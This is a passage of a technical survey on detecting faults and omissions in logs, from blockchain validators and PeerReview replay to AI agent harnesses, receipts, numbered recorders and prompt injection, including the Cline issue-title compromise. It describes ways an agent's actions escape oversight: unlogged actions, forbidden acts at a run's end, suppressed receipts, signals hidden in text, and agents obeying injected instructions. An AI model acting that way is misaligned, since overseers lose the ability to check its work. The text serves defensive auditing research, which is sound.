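One option is to penalize both sides heavily. But validators are volunteers, and an attacker could run a mild version of the attack until staking became unprofitable, wait for honest validators to leave, and then attack the smaller group that remained. The other option is to penalize only those who appear absent, which punishes the victims. Buterin expects honest validators to respond by forming their own chain, where the attackers appear absent, and the market would decide which chain keeps its value. Because such a split is damaging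 and risky, he suggests penalizing both sides for small disruptions and capping what the online side can lose in large ones.

Under Ethereum's current rules, each validator earns less when others fail to vote, and validators earn nothing for voting during an inactivity leak. An attacker who drives others offline therefore loses income too.

On Tendermint chains, a single node can make another look absent. According to the survey *SoK*, each block lists the votes that confirmed the block before it, and its proposer may leave out any votes beyond the required two thirds. No later proposer can add them. Many of these chains use the Cosmos SDK, a toolkit that temporarily removes a validator if its votes appear in too few recent blocks, and may also take part of its deposit. A validator with a tenth of the voting power proposes a tenth of the blocks, so it could make an honest rival appear to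 miss a tenth of them. The original design relies on retaliation to discourage this, since the victim can leave out the proposer's vote when its own turn comes. This gives small validators little protection because they rarely get a turn.

### What courts infer from missing records

Courts have long had to decide how to treat records that one side fails to produce. In the United States, the current version of Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has governed lost electronic evidence since 2015. It applies if a party should have kept the information for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm.

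The court may go further only if it finds that the party meant to deprive the other side of the information. It may then presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party. Even gross negligence is not enough. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that information lost through negligence might have helped the side that lost it.

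The rule does not state how strong the proof of intent must be. In *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group* (2024), a federal appeals court required only that intent be more likely than not. It allowed judges to infer intent from circumstances such as when the deletion happened, how the party did it, and whether the party kept some records but not others. A 25 percent chance of guilt on the first day of silence falls well short of that standard. A five-in-six chance after a week would meet it, although a court would also want evidence about the particular suspect, not only about suspects in general.

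An audit challenge asks for records that B has signed for and should still hold, so Rule 37(b), on disobeying a court's order to hand something over, is a closer parallel than Rule 37(e), which covers lost records. Under Rule 37(b), the court may treat the disputed facts as established against the party that refuses, without finding that it destroyed anything. Inability to comply is a defence against the harshest outcome. In *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a court could not dismiss a company's case for failing to produce bank records when Swiss law prevented it from doing so and the company was not at fault.

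A judge can make this distinction because the judge knows the order arrived and can ask why the party did not obey. W does not know whether its challenge reached B or why no answer came. But W can still follow the rule's approach and try to replace lost evidence before drawing conclusions from the loss. A and C have signed records of their own dealings with B, so W can use those to reconstruct much of what B did, even without B's help. Only B's dealings with other faulty nodes may stay hidden.

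### Should silence count as a violation?

In theory, a node's silence is already a fault, if the silence is real. A protocol can therefore require nodes to answer and penalise those that don't, without guessing what they may be hiding. Some networks do this. *Aztec's New Slashing Design*, for a network built on top of Ethereum, lists inactivity first among six offences that validators' software detects and votes to punish, with penalties of 1, 5 or 25 percent of the deposit. The reason given is that validators going offline is the network's biggest risk. There is a good argument for penalising silence where a service depends on nodes being present and refusing to answer would otherwise be the cheapest way to hide a fault.

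A node's silence is a stronger argument for charging it for absence than for declaring it faulty. Charges can start small, grow while the silence lasts and stop when the node returns, so a correct node charged by mistake loses a limited sum. Exposure as faulty is permanent, so if silence were enough for it, one long outage could condemn a correct node.

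## How can a log verify and still leave actions out?

Suppose client A keeps private files in the space it borrowed from server B. B copies the files and sells them to a buyer who is not a node in the system. B's log holds A's request, B's grant and, months later, A's release of the units. The hashes match every authenticator B has signed, and replay produces the outputs the log records. The sale is not in the log, and no entry would lead a witness to suspect it.

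B's log has integrity because nobody has changed its entries since B committed to them. It lacks record completeness because B never wrote an entry for the sale. Hashes and signatures protect only integrity, and without that entry, no hash depends on the sale.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the integrity of AI agents' records on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. It separately measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, so a signed log that held one such action in ten would still get the top integrity grade. An entry can also lack important detail, for example if a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query. According to Zhao and colleagues, a September 2026 draft of an internet standard for agent identity has this weakness, because its minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested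 but not arguments such as an email's recipient.

### Which events must a node log?

PeerReview forces a node to log the messages it exchanges with correct nodes, because those nodes demand its authenticator for each message. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore promise to detect only faults "whose effects are observed by a correct node".

Replay catches some omissions, because logged outputs have to follow from logged inputs. Suppose B leaves C's release of 5 units out of its log but records the grant of 8 units to A that the release made possible. The reference copy has too few units to make the grant and sends nothing, so B fails the test. To hide an event, B must also leave out everything that followed from it, and it can do that only if none of those later events involved a correct node.

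Neither protection exposes B's sale of A's files, because the buyer demands no authenticator and reports nothing to the witnesses, and the sale changes nothing in B's later dealings with A or C. In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's classification, the sale is a non-observable fault. B can also hide what it does on its own machine, such as reading or deleting a file, and what it sends to a mail server or website that keeps no accountable log.

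A storage server does most of its work by exchanging messages with other nodes. AI agents mostly edit files, run commands and call services that don't take part in any such protocol, so nothing forces them to log most of their actions.

### The agent's own record

The software that runs an AI agent is called its harness. The language model outputs a request, for example to run a command. The harness runs the command, returns the output to the model and writes a log file, which is often the only record of the run.

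The harness's log is at least far more complete than the agent's own account. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. The agents' closing reports mentioned about one in eleven of the logged actions, and a model given only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. They used the harness's log as the reference because the agent does not write it. But the party that runs the agent usually runs the harness too, and nobody else confirms what the harness records.

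### Four emails in March

Zhao and colleagues use an invented firm to show what such a log can settle. The firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. Nobody can check this statement because it doesn't specify a period, a written policy or records that would settle it. Zhao and colleagues restate it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. Before the agent sends such an email, P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash.

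The agent logs its own actions, and an authorization server logs the grants it issues. Every external email must pass through a mail gateway, which logs deliveries and hashes each attachment.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that the emails in question met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one email broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records include every email in question and each one met the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

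| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A user approved that grant for this recipient and file | Delivered, with the same recipient and hash | Met P-7 |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the agent's chat window, no grant | No grant | Delivered to an outside address | Broke P-7 |
| tx-31 | No grant | Lost for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |
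| Fourth email | No entry | No grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March, provided the authorization server's log is complete for the period when someone could have approved a grant. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation under the user's account, but the agent's own software wrote that entry, and P-7 requires a grant from the server. For tx-31, the grant may have been recorded in the hour of the server's log that the firm lost while moving its storage, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.

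The agent's log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four. Checking the log would not reveal the fourth, because the log's signatures are valid and its hash chain is unbroken. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that it does not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The auditor cannot tell which, because the gateway records only the account. The auditor could tell if the gateway also recorded which program sent each email.

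Nobody outside the firm holds a copy of the final hash in the agent's log, so the firm could have removed the email's entry and recomputed the chain, as B could before it handed out authenticators. An outside copy would rule this out, but the agent might still never have logged the email.

### Why a stronger seal does not help

Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two emails with valid grants, and must judge the claim that every email the agent sent had a valid grant. The agent may have sent only those two emails, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so "supported" and "contradicted" could each be wrong, and an auditor who must never be wrong has to answer "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues prove a general lemma that a rule that never gives a false verdict must return "undecidable" whenever the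 same records fit one history in which a claim holds and another in which it fails.

Client A can't prove that a silent server is at fault for a similar reason, but a late acknowledgement may still arrive and clear the server. Waiting doesn't help when the agent leaves out an action, because that action need not produce any later message.

The lemma implies that no sound rule can ever return "supported" if an action that breaks the policy could always have taken place without changing any of the records that the audited party does not write. It also implies that signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the hashes cannot make up for this missing coverage, since an action that the agent never logged alters none of them. Likewise, if only the agent records that a person approved an email, the same records also fit a history in which nobody did.

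Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting one. A single email in the gateway's log can refute the firm's statement if the agent sent it and no grant in the complete log of grants covers it. To support the statement, the auditor needs evidence about every email and evidence that there were no others.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions but never record actions they did not take. They also assume that log writers such as the gateway are accurate and outside that team's control. The first assumption can fail because a harness can invent entries, but a firm has little reason to invent violations of its own policy. The second is harder to satisfy, and the verdicts depend heavily on it.

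Financial auditors find transactions missing from a company's books by tracing from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, into the books. An agent's log usually has no such outside source to compare it with.

The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap. Its Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who must write them. Under a July 2026 amendment, the requirement applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028.

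### What deployed harnesses record

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI, and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep only an append-only log written by the same software that runs the agent. One of these three adds a checksum, but computes it itself. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the review, also found no such record, and agreed with the first model on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks.

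To test what a hash chain would add, researchers gave one to aider, a coding assistant, and modified the program to write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a statement the model had never made, that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 records because it was computed over whatever the program wrote.

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, loses content even when unmodified. It accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends several in one reply, or uses an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness refuses the reply and asks again, without saving the reply or the refusal. When GPT-5.5 drove the agent, 37 of its 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, with gaps in 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent did not carry out the refused calls, so the records still show what the agent did, but not everything the model tried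 to do.

Only 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. Most of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study came from Claude Code, which Dai and colleagues did not examine because its source code is not public.

### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a close reader can tell that a record is false. They had five harnesses work on fourteen programming tasks and altered 115 of the resulting records in one place each, by removing, changing or adding an entry. They showed a model each altered record beside the original, and revised their method until the model picked the altered version only 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Three models and a panel of people then read the records one at a time.

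| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught most of the alterations, but it also labeled two in five unaltered records as altered. Removed entries were harder for the other two models to detect. Claude detected 39 percent of them and DeepSeek 22 percent.

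Dai and colleagues asked Claude directly whether each record from the modified aider was a faithful account. It answered no for 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply and for 5 of the 13 honest ones, which is hardly a difference. It caught the invented statement about the tests all 14 times, because the record contained no test output to go with it. A missing entry may leave no such inconsistency. More capable models may well catch more alterations that leave traces, but by the argument from two histories, none can catch an omission that leaves a record consistent with an honest run.

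The readers also overestimated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Dai and colleagues asked each model to quote the passages behind its answers, and labelled every passage by who had written it. Claude put the share at 87 percent, but it was actually 69 percent. Gemini put it at 96 percent and DeepSeek at 94, but the actual shares were 41 and 48 percent. The three models still identified the bug the agent was working on in 74 to 91 percent of runs, so a record can be very useful to a reader who cannot check it.

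### A second writer

A second writer is a party outside the audited node's control that keeps its own record of the same events. In the March example, it is the mail gateway. Any harness has to call the model and act on the machine, so Dai and colleagues built a second writer that records both. One program sits between the harness and the model and logs every request and reply. Another logs every process that starts and every file that changes. The harness cannot write to the resulting ledger, which has its own hash chain and regular timestamps from a public service.

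A script then compares the ledger with the harness's record. The harness omitted any message that appears only in the ledger, and it invented or changed any message that appears only in the record.

In the main test, GPT-5.5 drove three of the harnesses through 84 runs. Dai and colleagues set the rules for the comparison before the first run, so they could not fit them to the results. They then altered 66 of the records. The comparison caught 64 of these, including 29 of 30 removed entries, and reported no invented or changed entries in the 84 unaltered records. It reported omissions in 15 of the unaltered records, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

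Rules might raise no false alarms only because they are too lax to flag anything. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared unaltered records with the ledger of the wrong run, and the rules flagged every record. They later repeated the test on the two remaining harnesses, where the rules caught 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add entries that would pass. Entries with new text never passed, but entries that repeated a sentence the agent had written always did, because the rules required only that the ledger contain that sentence somewhere. The researchers then changed the rules so that each ledger entry could be used to verify only one entry in the record. This stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it caused two false alarms on 21 unaltered records from one harness.

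The ledger can show that the record is complete only if the harness cannot bypass it. In the main test, the harness ran in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. This isolation is practical for programming tasks of at most seven minutes. An agent that has to send emails or browse the web needs other exits, and each one needs its own recorder.

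Whoever runs the isolated environment could rewrite the ledger. The model provider also stores the calls, so Dai and colleagues retrieved its copies of all 708 calls from the main test and found they matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

### A harness that lies to the model

A log of the messages between harness and model records them accurately, but the messages themselves may be false. Dai and colleagues modified a harness so that, when a test failed, it changed the output to a pass before the model or the record received it. The record and the log of model traffic therefore matched, because both contained the false pass.

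The part of the ledger that logs processes records exit codes, the numbers programs return when they end. A failing test run returns a nonzero exit code. The modified harness had a failing result to change in 11 of 14 runs. Checking the exit codes exposed the false report in all 11 and raised no alarm in 14 runs with a harness that reported results accurately.

In 12 of the 14 runs the agent fixed the bug despite the false test results. In the other two, Claude read the harness's record and correctly reported that the bug was still there. When it also had the ledger, which contained the false test result, it reported that the bug was gone. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a second record can mislead a reader if it repeats something the suspect told both writers.

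Exit codes show little beyond success or failure. The harness never sends the last output of a run back to the model, so if it changes that output, the ledger has nothing to compare with the text. The comparison missed one such change in the main test.

### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Dai and colleagues' ledger needs a sandbox that somebody else controls. An agent's owner may not have one, because many agents run on another company's machines. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the services an agent calls do the recording.

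The agent presents an access token with every call. The token contains the owner's public encryption key and its issuer's signature, so the agent cannot replace the key. After handling a call, the service writes a receipt with the action type, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a transparency log, which is a public append-only list. Independent parties sign the list's latest hash, so its operator cannot quietly change old entries. The owner later looks up every receipt that carries the token's hash.

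Neither an agent nor the company that runs it can forge these receipts, because they do not have the services' signing keys. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes and requires less than half a millisecond of computing by the service. If the gateway in the March example had issued such receipts, the auditor could have looked for one that matched the fourth email and carried the hash of the agent's token. That would have helped show whether the sender had presented the agent's token or had only used its account.

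An agent can avoid leaving receipts by calling only services that don't issue them. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and describes it as the protocol's most fundamental limitation, because the owner of an agent with no receipts cannot tell whether it was idle or using such services. A service can also collude with the company that runs the agent and issue false receipts. Figuera therefore assumes that the agent calls at least one honest service, and suggests that owners be wary when only one service issues a receipt for an action that should have involved others.

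The owner may also not receive every receipt. Suppose the transparency log holds twenty receipts for a token and the log's operator returns ten. Each comes with an inclusion proof, a short series of hashes that shows the receipt is in the log. All ten proofs are valid, but nothing in them shows that ten more receipts exist. This can happen even with an honest operator, because Rekor, the public log that Sello uses, does not index the field the owner would search by.

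Figuera lists three remedies, none of which the first version of Sello includes. The owner can download the whole log and search it, which takes a lot of resources. The services can publish each receipt in several logs, so that one dishonest operator cannot hide it. Or the operator can sign a statement that its answer was complete for the log at a given size. Anyone who then finds a receipt within that size that was missing from the answer can use the signed statement to prove the omission.

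The bigger obstacle is that services would have to issue the receipts, and Figuera says none do yet. A service gains nothing by issuing receipts about somebody else's agent. Figuera suggests this could change if regulators required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions that came with one, or if customers paid more for services that issued them.

### Numbering the messages

With numbered messages, the recipient can see that one is missing without knowing what it contained. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) applies this to groups of AI agents. It puts recorders at five points that an agent has to pass to act: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages to other agents, writes to memory and delegation of work. The recorders are not agents, and they keep their signing keys in protected hardware. Each numbers the entries on every channel separately and publishes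 hashes of its log. If the log for an agent's tool calls contains entries 41, 42 and 44, the auditor knows that somebody removed an entry and roughly when.

A missing entry 43 leaves a gap because the recorder assigned that number before the entry was removed. If the recorder never logs an action, the next action gets number 43 and the log has no gap. Numbering therefore shows when someone has removed an entry, but not when the recorder never logged an action.

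The check also works only when another entry follows the missing one. If somebody removes entry 43 and the agent then stops, the log ends at 42 and shows no gap. An agent could therefore take one forbidden action at the end of its run, and an accomplice could delete the entry without leaving a gap.

Sardianos and colleagues want the party that deploys the agents to publish a signed list in advance of the channels that have recorders and the known channels that don't. If records are missing from a channel listed as having a recorder, an investigator can tell that somebody lost or removed them. If the channel is listed as having no recorder, the investigator knows that no records were made. Nobody has built HANSARD, and the paper leaves open whether a busy system could handle the overhead of recording at all five points.

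### Regular signs of life

Heartbeats, which are messages sent at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened, can help reveal entries missing from the end of a log. If a recorder signs a statement every minute giving the number of its latest entry, an auditor who has a statement giving 43 can tell that a log later presented as ending at 42 is incomplete.

Figuera sketches another use for heartbeats but has not built it. The agent's token would name a few services that must issue a receipt every few seconds, even if the agent has not called them. If those receipts stopped during a session, the owner would have evidence that somebody was suppressing them. The company that runs the agent could block these receipts, so Figuera suggests that services also send them straight to the owner.

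A missing heartbeat is still a missing message, so on its own it justifies only suspicion. Heartbeats that arrive on time show that the services and their connections are working, but not what the agent did through a service that issues no receipts.

### What no independent record covers

A log can verify and still omit an action that no independent system records. For example, an agent might copy a confidential file into a shared folder that nobody monitors. The harness can leave the copy out of its log, no service issues a receipt, and no numbered channel has a gap. The auditor must then return "undecidable" on a claim that the agent never copied such files, however good the agent's log is. A court may sometimes draw conclusions when a party loses a record it should have kept, but here the auditor has no sign that there was anything to record.

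The deploying party can reduce unrecorded actions by blocking every exit that has no recorder, as Dai and colleagues did. This restricts what the agent can do, and the auditor still has to trust whoever set up the restrictions. Sardianos and colleagues point out that agents can still hide signals in text that looks harmless, so a log may contain every word of a conversation without revealing what the agents told each other.

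The recorder may also collude with the party it records. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can prevent this within one organisation. A second organisation's records can reveal the collusion, but not prevent it, if they conflict with the first organisation's records. Sardianos and colleagues therefore require matching evidence from recorders in separate organisations before an investigator may name a responsible party.

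The March example only partly meets this standard, because different teams at the same firm run the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway. Having separate teams is enough if the suspect is the agent or the team that runs it. If the suspect is the firm, it could also delete the fourth email from the gateway's log, and the auditor would find two records that agree on three emails. The fourth would still be in the recipient's mailbox, but the auditor would not know whose mailbox to ask about.

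## Why can replay not check an input from outside?

Even a complete log can start from a false input, as with the faulty weather station in Haeberlen and colleagues' example. Suppose the station and a harbour are both nodes. One calm morning the station's sensor measures a light breeze, but the station logs a gale reading and announces a gale. The harbour closes, and the ships lose a day. The station's witnesses find no fault in its log.

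### What a witness does with the reading

During replay, the witness gives its reference copy of the software the gale reading from the log. The copy announces a gale, which matches the announcement in the log. This confirms that the announcement follows from the reading, but the witness has not checked the reading, which it took from the station's own log.

Messages from other nodes are harder to invent, because a node would need the sender's authenticator to log one. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a 2026 paper on signed records for AI agents, notes that when agents pass work to one another, an honest sender can confirm what an agent received, but a dishonest sender and receiver can together present a consistent fabrication. A wind sensor signs nothing and keeps no record, so the station can invent a reading without help.

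To save bandwidth in PeerReview, a node that sends its log to a witness replaces the outputs with their hashes, since the witness will compute the outputs anyway. The witness cannot compute the inputs, so the node must send in full every input that the software uses, and the witness has nothing to compare them with.

The seed of a random number generator can be an input of this kind. Suppose a node runs a lottery using a seed from its own hardware. It could try seeds in private until a friend wins, and then log only that seed. Replay would reproduce the draw exactly.

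### The same messages from a correct station

The limit also follows from the definitions in Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's theory of fault detection, so it does not depend on how PeerReview works. The following argument applies those definitions to the station.

The wind sensor counts as the station's terminal, since other nodes cannot observe it. A node's protocol is a function α that takes the node's state σ and its inputs I, from the terminal or from other nodes, and gives a new state and outputs O:

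α(σ, I) = (σ′, O)

A node is correct if some sequence of states, beginning with the protocol's initial state, makes every one of its events fit α.

Let t be the reading the sensor gives and t′ the reading the station acts on. In the actual execution, e, the station receives t but sends what α prescribes for t′, and continues from there. A second execution, e′, is the same as e except that the sensor gives t′.

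- The station is correct in e′, because it sends what α prescribes for the reading it received.
- Every other node receives and sends the same messages in e′ as in e. If it was correct in e, it is correct in e′.
- The observers' evidence concerns only messages, which are the same in both executions, so e′ fits every positive and negative fact that they have.

If all the other nodes are correct, e′ is therefore a plausible execution with no faulty nodes. The set π(φ±, all nodes) contains e′, so it is not empty. This makes the station's fault non-observable, and no detector can catch it.

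More logging does not help, because anything the station writes in its log is only another message from the station. Calm readings from neighbouring stations would not be proof either. The theory does not link one node's terminal input to another's, so an execution can be correct even if one station measures a gale and its neighbours measure a breeze.

The argument holds only if a correct station could have acted on the reading t′. A protocol can make some lies provable by restricting which readings a correct station may act on.

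### Which lies can a protocol rule out?

Suppose the protocol requires the station to read the wind speed every hour as a whole number of metres per second. It must discard any reading above 60 and announce the others, adding a gale warning at 18 or more. The sensor measures 3, a light breeze, and the station can respond in several ways:

| Reading in the log | Announcement | What the reference copy does | Result |
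|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Announces 3 | No fault |
| 20 | 20, gale | Announces 20, gale | Passes, although the station lied |
| 3 | 20, gale | Announces 3 | Exposed |
| 75 | 75, gale | Discards the reading | Exposed |

A station that announces a false 20 must also put it in the log, which is easy to do. But a station cannot justify announcing 75 with a false log entry, because a correct station never announces a speed above 60. A single signed announcement of 75 therefore proves a commission fault, even if the sensor is broken, because the protocol tells the station to discard readings above 60.

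Additional rules catch more lies. If the station must also announce the day's highest speed at midnight, announcing 20 after hourly speeds that never passed 12 would contradict its own signed announcements. But a station that invents a consistent storm, with readings of 12, 16 and 20, still passes. Strict rules can also block true readings from an honest station, such as 75 in a violent hurricane when the limit is 60.

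### The letter and the spirit of a protocol

Haeberlen and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. A node can follow all of a protocol's rules and still defeat its purpose, and replay can only enforce the rules. In their shared storage system, for instance, a user with 500 free gigabytes may declare zero, and the witness's copy of the software accepts that input just as the user's own copy does.

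Suppose the designers now require every user to contribute at least 10 gigabytes. If the user declares zero, his signed declaration proves the fault. If he declares 10 and then signs a refusal to store a file while he has room left, replay exposes him. If he ignores the request, the others suspect him. The freeloader therefore has to store the 10 gigabytes the designers wanted, but nobody can prove that he has another 490 to spare.

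The stricter rule works only if other users can check every excuse it allows. If users may refuse files whenever their disks are full, a freeloader can declare 10 gigabytes and then falsely report that his disk is full. The designers have to require users to keep that space free, so an honest user with only 5 gigabytes cannot join.

The toy lending protocol has a similar gap because Haeberlen and colleagues did not design it to prevent deadlock, in which nodes wait for each other forever. Suppose client A holds all 10 units of server B and is waiting for units of a second server, D, while client C holds all of D's units and is waiting for B's. Neither client will release its units until it gets the others. Every node has followed the protocol and every log passes replay, but neither client can make progress. If the protocol required clients to ask B before D, C's request to B while holding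 D's units would be a provable fault.

### One log, three histories

The harbour's lost day could have happened in at least three ways, and in each the station's log contains a reading of 20 and a gale warning.

| What happened | Who was responsible | Result of replay |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor measured 3, and the station logged 20 | The station | No fault |
| Somebody held a fan to the sensor, and the station logged the 20 it received | The person with the fan | No fault |
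| The sensor measured a real gale, which died down before any ship would have met it | Nobody | No fault |

Replay detects no fault in any of these cases. Under Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's definitions, the station is faulty only if it invented the reading. The person with the fan is not a node, so the terms "correct" and "faulty" do not apply to that person. The harbour is not faulty in any of them, because it holds the station's signed warning and closing was the right response. An investigator can therefore follow the signatures back to the station, where the information entered the system, but no further.

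Since the three logs are identical, no rule based on the log alone can treat the cases differently. If the station has to pay whenever a gale fails to reach the ships, it also pays when somebody tricked its sensor and when the wind simply dropped. If it never has to pay, it can report false gales to help a rival harbour. The parties could still agree in advance that the station is responsible for its sensor. This would give the station a reason to guard the sensor, but an honest station would also have to pay when somebody else tricked it.

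### Cheating at Counter-Strike

In *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010), Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues extended replay from a single program to a whole computer. They ran an operating system and its programs in a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The software running the virtual machine logged every network message and every other input that could not be recomputed during replay, such as a keystroke or clock reading, along with its exact timing. This let them replay programs whose source code they did not have.

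The system was tried on Counter-Strike, an online shooting game. The players agree on a copy of the operating system and the game before they start. Any player can then replay another player's log on a clean copy, during the game or afterwards.

The researchers examined 26 cheats from internet forums and concluded that an audit would detect all of them. Players had to install each cheat inside the virtual machine, which changed the software and made the replay diverge from the log. Detecting 22 of the cheats depended on this installation, so a version rebuilt to run outside the virtual machine might escape. An audit would detect the other four in any form, because they made the player's machine send messages that no honest game could send. For example, a player with 30 bullets cannot fire 31 shots, whatever cheat he uses. The researchers also ran four of the 26 cheats, and each time the cheater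 failed the audit and the honest players passed.

An aimbot, a cheat that aims the player's weapon for him, usually runs inside the virtual machine, but somebody could rebuild it to run outside. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a hypothetical version that feeds false mouse movements in through the USB port. A determined cheater could even point a camera at the screen and have a second computer work the keyboard with a robot arm. Either way, the log would contain ordinary inputs, the clean copy would fire the same shots when it replayed them, and the cheater would pass the check.

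Replay cannot check an outside input because of their definition of a correct machine. A machine is correct if the reference machine can produce the same network output from the same starting state and the same network inputs. The definition does not mention the keyboard or mouse, so it allows any output that some sequence of keystrokes and mouse movements would produce. Replay accepts the aimbot's perfect shot because a very good player could have made it, and accepts a reading of 20 because a sensor could have measured it. It rejects the 31st bullet because no player could have fired it.

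Network inputs are better protected than keyboard inputs. The log records each incoming message twice, once with the sender's signature and once as the data that the game reads, so an auditor can see if the player changed it in between. Signed keystrokes would protect keyboard inputs in a similar way, but they would not reveal a robot arm pressing the keys.

The researchers had to stop players from installing software during a game. If a player downloaded a cheat, the download would be one more input in the log, and the replay would install the cheat again without any discrepancy. Flaws in the agreed software cause the same problem. If a player breaks into the game through a security hole, the clean copy has the same hole, so the replay repeats the break-in without revealing a fault. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that auditors use the replay to run analyses that are too slow for a live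 game, such as taint tracking, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through the program.

Although replay cannot check outside inputs, cheating is still much harder than before, because building an outside aimbot takes far more skill and effort than downloading a patch.

### Agents that obey what they read

An AI agent takes its instructions as text, and the web pages and emails it reads are also text. If a page contains an instruction to do something the user never asked for, the agent may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and attackers already use it. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). Another company, Barracuda, found phishing emails designed to deceive both the human reader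 and an AI assistant (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026).

The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an AI bot to sort the reports that people posted publicly about their software. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays an account from the blog grith.ai, says that an attacker put an instruction into the title of a report and the bot carried it out. This gave the attacker the credential for publishing new versions of Cline. For about eight hours on 17 February 2026, anyone who installed Cline's command-line version also received a second AI agent without agreeing to it. This version was downloaded about 4,000 times. Cline's makers said they had seen no malicious behaviour but had not authorised the installation, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

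Suppose the bot had kept a tamper-evident log and a witness had replayed it. The log would hold the title, the model's reply and the bot's commands. If the model ran deterministically, a reference copy would give the same reply to the same title, and the witness would find no fault. The bot was correct by the theory's definition, because its protocol was to do whatever this model does with the text it receives. The reference copy would have the same weakness, as with the security hole in the game. The log would still help investigators, who could read the title and see what had triggered the bot.

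*Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) records an agent's model and tool calls and replays a run by returning the stored results instead of making the calls again. In tests, it detected all 1,470 alterations that changed the meaning of recorded runs and raised no alarm on 120 permitted edits. But Syed and Silaghi write that Pollard "cannot validate the truth of a model response" and that a replay cannot prove that an outside service was correct when it answered. If a tool fetched a page with hostile text, Pollard would return the same hostile text during replay.

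A record can at least stop people from changing the inputs later. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines agent nonrepudiation, a property that prevents both the agent and its operator from later denying a recorded action, changing its place in the order, or claiming that the agent saw different inputs. After an injection, the operator could not swap the hostile page in the record for a harmless one. But the property covers only the inputs observed at the time, which may have been false from the start.

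An auditor also has to trust the software that observed the outside inputs. *NovaFabric* (2026), another recording system for agents, guarantees only that its evidence is consistent with what it observed crossing the system's boundary. It lists the path by which it captures that evidence among the things its users must trust.

### Judging the action instead of the reply

An auditor can hold a hijacked agent to account more easily by checking its actions against a written rule than by replaying the model. If hidden text persuades the agent in the March example to send a file without a grant, the email breaks policy P-7, whatever the agent had read. The run would still pass a replay, because the agent's replies would match the model's.

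In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) build a system around such rules. They assume that hostile text can corrupt the model unnoticed, so they restrict what a corrupted model can do. A contract lists the actions a run may take. A gateway allows or refuses each action, and only one component has the credentials to carry it out.

In Rhodes and Kang's worked example, an agent looks up how a company's shares performed over two weeks. If somebody later replaces the recorded price data, the hashes no longer match and the record fails its check. But if the price service had sent false prices, the hashes would match and the record would pass. Rhodes and Kang describe replay as a test of internal consistency under the recorded conditions. They also warn that a contract that authorises harmful actions will produce a valid record of harm.

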